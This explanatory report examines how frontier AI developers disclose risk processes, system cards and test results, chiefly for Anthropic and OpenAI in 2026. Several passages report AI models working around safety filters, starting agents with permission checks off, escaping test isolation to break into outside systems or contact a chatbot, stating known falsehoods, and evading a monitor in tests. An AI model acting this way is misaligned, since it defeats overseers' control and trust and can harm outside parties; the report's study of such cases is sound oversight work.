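# What frontier AI developers disclose: risk processes, individual models and information for different audiences

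## What are the three kinds of disclosure, and what is each meant to achieve?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Disclosure means the information about those models and their dangers that the companies publish or share with selected outsiders. It includes rules for managing risk, long documents that accompany new models, private reports for governments and evaluators, and usage notes for customers. Most of these practices began in 2023 or later as voluntary promises. California and the European Union have since made parts of them legal duties.

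The reason for disclosure is that a developer can see things about its model that nobody else can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards.) While Anthropic's staff were using the model, the company's monitoring caught it working around safety filters, or starting other AI agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. Nobody could work out that rate without Anthropic's logs.

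The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide prepared for the first AI Safety Summit, describes a "large information asymmetry" between developers and the people who oversee or use their systems. The guide collects practices that some companies already followed and others that academics and civil society were still discussing. The government offered these as options for a very small number of companies and did not require anyone to adopt them. One of the guide's nine chapters covers reporting and information sharing and sorts disclosure into three categories.

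### The three categories

Process-level information, which the UK government calls "model-agnostic", covers how a developer assesses and manages risk regardless of the model. The guide suggests that developers explain to governments and other AI companies how they assess and reduce risk. They would also explain their internal governance to governments, with an update about every 12 months. Process-level information also includes reports of any breach of the company's security and any case in which an AI system, released or not, causes or nearly causes substantial harm. Each report would give the dates, the place, the people and models involved, and how the company might have avoided the incident. Incidents usually involve a particular model, but the reports are meant to help authorities see patterns and anticipate further incidents.

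Model-specific information concerns one named model. Here the guide's list is much longer, and it follows the model through its life.

| Stage | Recipient | Suggested contents |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Government | Outline of the model, its data and its planned computing power; evidence from smaller models that the training run is safe enough; dangerous capabilities the developer predicts; plans for testing |
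| During training | Government | Updates at each checkpoint; test results, including dangerous capabilities and whether the developer expected them; changes in the outside world that alter the risk |
| At deployment | Government in full, the public in part | Appropriate and inappropriate uses; training data; biases and limitations; test results; capabilities before and after safeguards; plans for monitoring |

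In the last row, the guide asks for a model's capabilities before safeguards are applied as well as after, since users may find ways around a safeguard and a thief who steals the model can remove it. It also asks how much time and money went into the testing, how expert and independent the testers were, and how much access they had. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a reassuring result is only due to weak testing.

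Stakeholder-tailored information is the same process-level and model-specific information, in fuller or shorter versions for particular readers. Under the guide's scheme, central government bodies, including security agencies and regulators, receive everything. Independent evaluators receive much of the same, case by case. Other developers get lessons and highlights, customers get what they need to use the model safely, and the public gets summaries. The guide gives the example of a test for dangerous capabilities. Publishing a summary of the results may be good, but a detailed account of how the testers elicited the capability could help someone else do the same.

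### One test in three forms

Tests of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon show how the categories fit together.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of process-level disclosure. It sets out the company's rules for judging when a model is dangerous and what the company must then do. It also commits Anthropic to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the results. A model has what Anthropic calls CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

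The model-specific part reports a result. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It released Fable 5.1, the general-use version of the same model, with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. The card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, followed in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its findings at length. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

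Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with that decision but objected that readers could not tell what higher number would have changed it. The objection is serious because Anthropic states the rule in words and the result in numbers, and an outsider who has both still cannot check how Anthropic applied one to the other. In 2023 the UK government had asked for thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, though it conceded that the science of testing was too young for a complete set of such criteria. The rule can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes to the policy, so a reader who compares results across the year has to check which version applied. Readers can do this because Anthropic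 posts each version with a marked-up copy of the changes.

Tailoring means adjusting how much of this information each audience sees. Under the UK government's scheme, officials would receive the full account of the biological tests, including the methods that drew out the model's best performance, while the public would receive the conclusion and some overall figures. Anthropic already has two versions of its Risk Report, a private one and a public one with some passages removed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, received the private version and much other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. That review covered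 AI systems that speed up AI research. On biology, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, enlarge its trials with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments.

### What each purpose depends on

The UK government gives four purposes for disclosure: to help governments oversee AI, spread good practice among developers, let users make informed choices, and raise public trust. It says only that transparency can achieve these purposes, and publication alone achieves none of them.

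Oversight requires an authority that has a mandate to receive the information and receives it before the decision it bears on. The authority also needs staff who can judge a technical argument and some power to act if the argument is bad. The guide calls for a report before training starts because a government that first hears of a dangerous model on release day can only react. It notes that in 2023 governments were still working out which institutions should have the mandate to receive such reports.

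For good practice to spread, one developer has to describe a method in enough detail for another to copy it, and the second has to read the description, find that the method suits its own models, and judge it worth the expense. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) optimistically suggests that a developer that learns of a new capability or risk elsewhere may revise its own safety framework, and that shared information may also improve emergency plans, internal audits and customer screening. It does not explain why a company would adopt a safeguard because a competitor had described one. Competition also limits what companies share. The UK government expects them to share process-level information more readily than model-specific information, which is more commercially sensitive. Companies therefore have most reason to withhold much of what a rival's safety team could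 use, such as the details of a test that exposed a problem. As a partial remedy, the government's guide proposes that governments collect sensitive material and pass it on to the industry in aggregated or anonymous form.

To choose between models based on disclosure, users must be able to see the information, understand it, compare it with the same information about another model, and switch to that model. Any of these conditions can fail. Someone who uses an AI product built by a downstream provider, a business that builds on another company's model, may not know which model is inside. Length can also be an obstacle, as Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long. The UK government compares disclosure to medicine leaflets and nutritional information on food. Shoppers can compare two packets because both list the same things in the same units, but frontier developers set their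 own thresholds. Some evidence suggests that documentation lacks detail where users need it most. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that developers mostly describe the model, its training data and its intended use, and neglect its limitations and how they evaluated it. That paper covers models whose weights anyone can download, so its conclusion only partly applies to the long cards of the largest companies.

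The guide refers to choices about "whether and how" to use AI, and deciding how to use it requires less than deciding whether to. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do, when it judges the harm to be low. A business that builds a customer service tool on the model can respond by rewriting the tool's instructions. It needs only a finding it can understand and act on, without a rival model or a comparison.

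Public trust is the least straightforward of the four. For a disclosure to build trust, people have to hear of it, usually through journalists or experts, and believe it, and it has to be relevant to whether the developer deserves confidence. The UK government expects disclosure to increase trust, and trust to drive the adoption of AI. But a candid disclosure may contain bad news. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. A reader might reasonably trust the company more for admitting this but trust its models less. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, put the aim differently in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a UK government press release of May 2024. He expected new commitments on disclosure to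 help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. By that standard, a disclosure succeeds if it damages a careless company's reputation.

### Where the categories came from

Model-specific disclosure is the oldest kind. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) proposed a standard document for each model so that potential users could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. The template had nine sections, and the two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxicity detector, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts. It included ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, had no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Those entered through politics, when seven companies accepted the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure,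 and Trustworthy AI* (2023) in July 2023 and eight more joined that September](https://).

 

<!-- Editor's fix: the S7 marker just above contains a stray link fragment; it should read eight more joined that September. -->

The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new release, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. They would include findings on dangerous capabilities only so far as these were "responsible to publicly disclose". They also promised to publish their safety procedures and to work toward sharing information on risks with one another and with governments, so the promises already included all three kinds of disclosure in rough form. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market.

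The split between public and private versions became explicit in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under Commitment VII, they will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets at a cost greater than the benefit to society. Companies "should still share" the fuller details they keep out of public documents with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Companies judge for themselves when the exception applies, and the commitment to share privately is weaker than the commitment to publish. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so the text does not expressly include the many other countries whose citizens use the model. It also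 does not specify which details should go to whom. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses that question for models still in development. Each company did firmly commit to publishing a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

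## What do developers publish about how they manage risk in general?

Most of what a frontier developer publishes about how it handles risk is in one document, a safety framework such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists twelve developers that have published one, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These frameworks have similar components under different titles.

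Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but still used it in September to classify its new model, Astra.

### The parts of a framework

A framework first limits the risks it covers. OpenAI considers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that might cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Risks that don't meet these criteria go into a separate group for further research. This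 group includes sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI has planned responses to these risks but sets no High or Critical threshold for them, so a risk that nobody can yet measure well stays outside the main system, however serious it might be.

Anthropic sets thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons, for models in sensitive positions that might commit sabotage, and for automating research. Its table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

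Each threshold has safeguards attached. At OpenAI, a model has High capability if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic training to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft and have protections against misuse in place before release. A model has Critical capability if it introduces a new kind of danger, such as the creation of a novel biological agent. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025 it had not yet specified those safeguards, so its rule for Critical models in all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had.

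Since February 2026 Anthropic has listed, for each threshold, the safeguards it plans to adopt itself and those it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low. The two sets can differ widely. Where a model could help a well-funded team create a novel biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or altering the model, which is roughly level 4 on a five-level security scale from the think tank RAND. Anthropic promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons and will cover more kinds of use, and that it will give governments policy advice. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard on its own.

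The frameworks are less specific about tests. Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes quick tests that it can run on frequent new releases, and occasional deeper studies to confirm that the quick tests still work.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only when the case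 for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rival models already pose.

Anthropic promises a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish its findings under the framework with each frontier release. Anthropic's rules require an outside review when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, or when the trust asks for one. Otherwise, outside review is an aspiration. Anthropic's officers, its board or the trust decide whether redactions are significant. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism freely as long as they protect confidential details. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its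 own procedures, but not whether the procedures made anything safer.

Frameworks also include rules for changing them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text, with a log of the changes, by the day it takes effect. It does not have to give advance notice or get approval from a regulator or outside reviewer.

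### Could an outsider tell that a model had crossed a threshold?

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research in unusual detail. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI research done by AI brings about "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. Anthropic would compare the pace with what it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest pace over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, effective scale grows ninefold a year. Two years of such progress in one year would mean growth of about 81-fold.

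An outsider could follow part of this, because public benchmarks show roughly how fast released models are improving. But Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company. The evidence on whether a model could replace its researchers is also internal.

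OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model with suitable tools meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find and develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

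An outsider would have found it very hard to settle the matter independently. OpenAI attaches no numbers to "many" or "hardened", and a proper test requires a version of the model without its safeguards and realistic targets that the testers have permission to attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, says that some tests can rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that it has. The decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not show otherwise. This policy is cautious, but it means that a reader with every test result might still be unable to predict the decision.

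Google DeepMind describes its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in terms of harm. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in certain reference scenarios. A threshold based on harm is closer to what people care about than a list of skills, since a skilled model might add little to the danger. It is also harder to check, because a reader would need the scenarios and the harm estimate as well as the test results. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

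xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is a useful contrast because it contains numbers. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about subjects such as biological weapons. The system also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a published test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider can run MASK on a released model and compare the result with the limit. But a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. Both numbers also describe how the finished product behaves, so they reveal little about what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. A threshold can be easy to check and still be a poor guide to danger.

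### Why a company may keep two documents

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirement for a public framework. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. The voluntary policy has no thresholds for cyberattacks or for radiological or nuclear weapons.

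Anthropic says it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the dangers it considers most serious, rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives examples that include threats to human existence, whereas the statute defines the term with specific thresholds.

Such definitions can differ widely even between two documents from the same developer. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, covers the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. The threshold in its voluntary Preparedness Framework is harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which is not among the three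 categories that OpenAI tracks under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the newer document as an application of its relevant parts to specific legal duties.

The threat of fines may matter as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A cautious lawyer would put only promises the company is sure it can keep in the legal document, and anything more ambitious elsewhere. OpenAI's documents are at least consistent with this. The highest cybersecurity tier in the legal framework is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold in the voluntary one, but the instruction to halt development appears only beside the voluntary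 threshold. In the legal framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, which leaves it more room to continue development. Someone who wants to hold OpenAI to a promise therefore has to check which document contains it.

### The revisions of 2026

Anthropic's original policy promised that the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, replaced this with a narrower promise. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. In its view, if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic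 concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

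Anthropic presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. That is fair for reporting, because version 3.0 introduced the Risk Reports, but the new promise about pausing is much harder to check. An outsider checking the old rule had to find out whether the safeguards were adequate. Now the outsider also has to know what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to decide whether the condition applies.

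Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. By 2 April, it had met two of them. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then set more detailed goals for the research projects.

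Anthropic had made four smaller revisions to the policy by July. Readers had pointed out that its wording on faster AI progress could refer to the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 ruled out that interpretation. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic lists marked-up copies for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for version 3.0, which changed the most. Readers therefore have to find for themselves which promises Anthropic removed in that version, although a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been hard to read.

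OpenAI's rewrite followed a failure in July 2026, when one of its unreleased models got past the controls that kept it off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. On 18 August the company announced that its framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. By then it had also concluded that Astra might be at the Critical threshold, paused about two weeks of training on models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

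In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

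OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A detailed account in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers of protection: training the model to behave as its developers intend, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI depends mostly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet rely on the model to behave well. Later it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on filters. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

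Much of the November document describes what OpenAI already does, whereas the Preparedness Framework mostly sets rules for models that did not yet exist. OpenAI also cites a case in which its isolation failed. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a badly configured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, citing the company's report, monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. These figures are more informative than a promise to monitor because they show that the delay came after the behaviour was detected.

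### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, published their evaluation in December 2025, before these revisions. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By this standard, a company should first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It should then choose one set of measures for danger and another for safeguards. If danger reaches a certain level, safeguards must reach a matching level, or the company must pause.

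Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
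| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The scores may be low partly because the science is young, but that explanation is weakest for governance, where AI companies could copy procedures from other industries. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. In the other areas, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. On loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards.

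Stelling and colleagues based their percentages on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and some of the scoring was subjective. Their finding about wording depends less on the scoring scale. Most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, and a company that has promised only to consider a pause can continue development without breaking that promise.

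### Cheap to publish, easy to rewrite

A safety framework contains little that would help an attacker or a competitor, so a company risks little by publishing it, and one document can cover many models. It also gives employees, regulators and journalists a standard by which to judge the company. In October 2024 Anthropic measured its first year against its own policy and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush.

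In 2026, general documents hardly lasted longer than reports on single models. Anthropic published five versions of its document between February and July, and OpenAI announced its rewrite just as a model approached the highest threshold. Both companies had reasons, and rules from 2023 may well suit the systems of 2026 badly. But a threshold restrains a company only if the rule is still in force when a model reaches it. OpenAI's instruction to halt development was also weak because it applied only until OpenAI itself had specified adequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell such changes from sensible adaptation unless the company logs and explains them.

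A questionnaire from an outside body removes some of this freedom. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened one for organisations that follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan led in 2023. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions are about the organisation as a whole rather than a particular model. They are divided into seven sections, with topics including risk identification, security, governance, the labelling of AI-generated content and research on safety. By September 2025, when the OECD published its first analysis, 20 organisations had responded, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD found that some large technology companies used tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content, but few others did.

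Everyone answers the same questions, so readers can compare the replies and see when a company has skipped an awkward subject. But the organisations report on themselves, and the questionnaire sets no thresholds at which they must act. The questions also have to suit telecommunications companies and small software firms as well as frontier developers, so they cannot cover in depth the dangers that only the most capable models pose.

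## What do developers publish about a particular model?

The main document about a single model is its system card, which can be very long. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, ran to 319 pages (Willison, 2026). Developers also summarize their cards. Anthropic (2026) publishes summaries on its Transparency Hub website, and OpenAI (2026) opened its card for GPT-6 Astra with a numbered list of the most important safety points.

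### The parts of a card

In November 2026 Anthropic published a card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these are two forms of one model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. Readers of the card therefore have to check which form each number applies to.

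The card begins with the model's training. Mowshowitz found nothing meaningfully new in this part, and Anthropic's descriptions of training tend to be general. It describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from September, as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Its summary for the more capable Opus 5.5 is almost the same. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Mythos 5's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Google has disclosed more about some of these topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documents for five frontier models and found detailed sections on training data and architecture in Gemini 3's card.

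Gaps in what a developer discloses about training data affect how far a reader can trust the rest of what it publishes about the model. If test questions were also in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and an outsider who does not know what the data contained has to rely on the developer to disclose the problem.

The tests for dangerous abilities come next. The first group follows Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and covers biological threats, the automation of research, and the risk that the model acts in ways Anthropic did not intend. A separate part covers cyberattacks, which fall outside that policy's thresholds. OpenAI gives cyberattacks far more prominence and mentions Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity in the opening paragraph of its card.

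Anthropic then reports how the model handles harmful requests, including requests to act as an agent by, for instance, running code or using websites. For example, according to its summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, testers gave the model 61 harmful coding requests ten times each, and it refused 84.3% of the time. It helped with 98.9% of a matching set of permitted requests. The second figure is needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first test.

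Another test measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time overall, but 24.4% of the time when Haiku was operating a computer through its screen, so the overall rate understates the risk for customers who want Haiku for that job.

The alignment part is about the model's own conduct. In the November card, it covers cheating during training, impossible tasks, honesty, escapes from sandboxes (closed test environments), and goal-guarding, in which a model tries to keep training from changing its goals. Low scores on alignment tests can mislead. In one test of Haiku 5.5, Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from an automated monitor and checked whether Haiku could complete a harmful side task without the monitor catching it. Haiku succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49%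 for Opus 5.5. But Haiku often declined to try, so the 6% partly reflects its willingness rather than its skill.

Anthropic's cards for Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 don't cover ordinary capabilities, such as coding and scientific work, until the eighth section. Its product pages cover them at much greater length. The table of results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes some tests on which a competitor scored higher. At automating business workflows, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. The notes under the table are as important as the scores. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each company's score comes from a different set of tasks, so a buyer can learn very little from the gap.

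Outside testing appears in several places. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2's capabilities appears with the tests on automated research, and work by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, appears with the alignment tests.

Developers' reasons for releasing a model are largely judgements about which thresholds it reaches. Anthropic judges its smaller models by comparing them with Opus 5.5. It concludes that Sonnet 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds for weapons or autonomy because Opus does not reach them and Sonnet is weaker on most tests. For Haiku 5.5, it used only automated tests of chemical and biological ability and left out those with human experts and participants. This is a sensible way to save effort, but if Anthropic has misjudged the strongest model, the error carries over to the others.

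For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the finding that the risk from misalignment was low, but objected to Anthropic's judgement that the model had not reached the higher threshold for automated research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI research and development inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of overall AI progress, and faster research need not improve models at the same rate. But because METR's estimate is so close to two, Anthropic's decision depends heavily on how it converts faster research into overall progress.

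### Reading one result

The exercise with phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, helped Anthropic decide that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but every report scored low for feasibility. A reader who saw only these findings could reasonably be either alarmed or reassured.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, sets out what else a reader needs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues come from organisations including METR, GovAI and SecureBio, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and frontier developers. The paper argues that developers write model reports under commercial time pressure and often leave out basic details of method. Its checklist has 28 questions in six groups, though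 some are alternatives. For example, the questions about automated marking don't apply to a test that people mark.

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test relates to; the results that would show the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions; who or what marked the answers, and how far the markers agreed |
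| Elicitation | The exact version tested; the safeguards in force; the methods used to draw out the model's best performance |
| Model's performance | Average or best scores; the number of runs and the uncertainty; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they scored, or why there was no such group |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and what would have disproved it; predictions; the time allowed for review before release; disagreements |

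McCaslin and colleagues wrote their questions for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with scorable answers. Most of the questions also apply to exercises with human participants, though McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for those.

A reader of the phage result first needs to know what score would have changed Anthropic's conclusion, which Mowshowitz complained was missing. The STREAM checklist asks developers to report what results would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability and what conditions would disprove their overall conclusion. It also asks whether they set those conditions in advance, since a company that sets the threshold after seeing the score can always choose one that lets it pass.

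Non-specialists also need an explanation of how phages relate to weapons to judge the result. Phages do not infect people, and are presumably a safe substitute for viruses that do. How relevant the result is to a dangerous virus depends on how similar the work would be.

The participants used Mythos 5.2. This was a better choice than Fable for testing what the model can do, because Fable's stronger biological safeguards might have blocked some of the work. McCaslin and colleagues share the UK government's concern about results that come only from a safeguarded model. But Mythos has safeguards too, so readers need to know which of them were on.

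Teams in the exercise reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. A well-funded group could fix its tools and spend months on the work instead of 16 hours, so the low feasibility scores may understate what it could achieve with the same model.

The participants' answers and the graders' estimate that unaided work would take 15 working days are both opinions about what would have happened without the model. A second group of similar skill, attempting the task without AI, would provide a firmer human baseline. The graders' comparison with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, also depends on both exercises having similar tasks, participants and graders.

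The participants' skill also matters. McCaslin and colleagues point to earlier reports that described a model as better than the average human without defining which humans they meant. In the phage exercise, a team of phage experts submitted the highest-rated report. If experts get the most out of the model, it may be adding to their expertise more than replacing it. That would be some evidence against CB-2, but one report is too few to settle the question.

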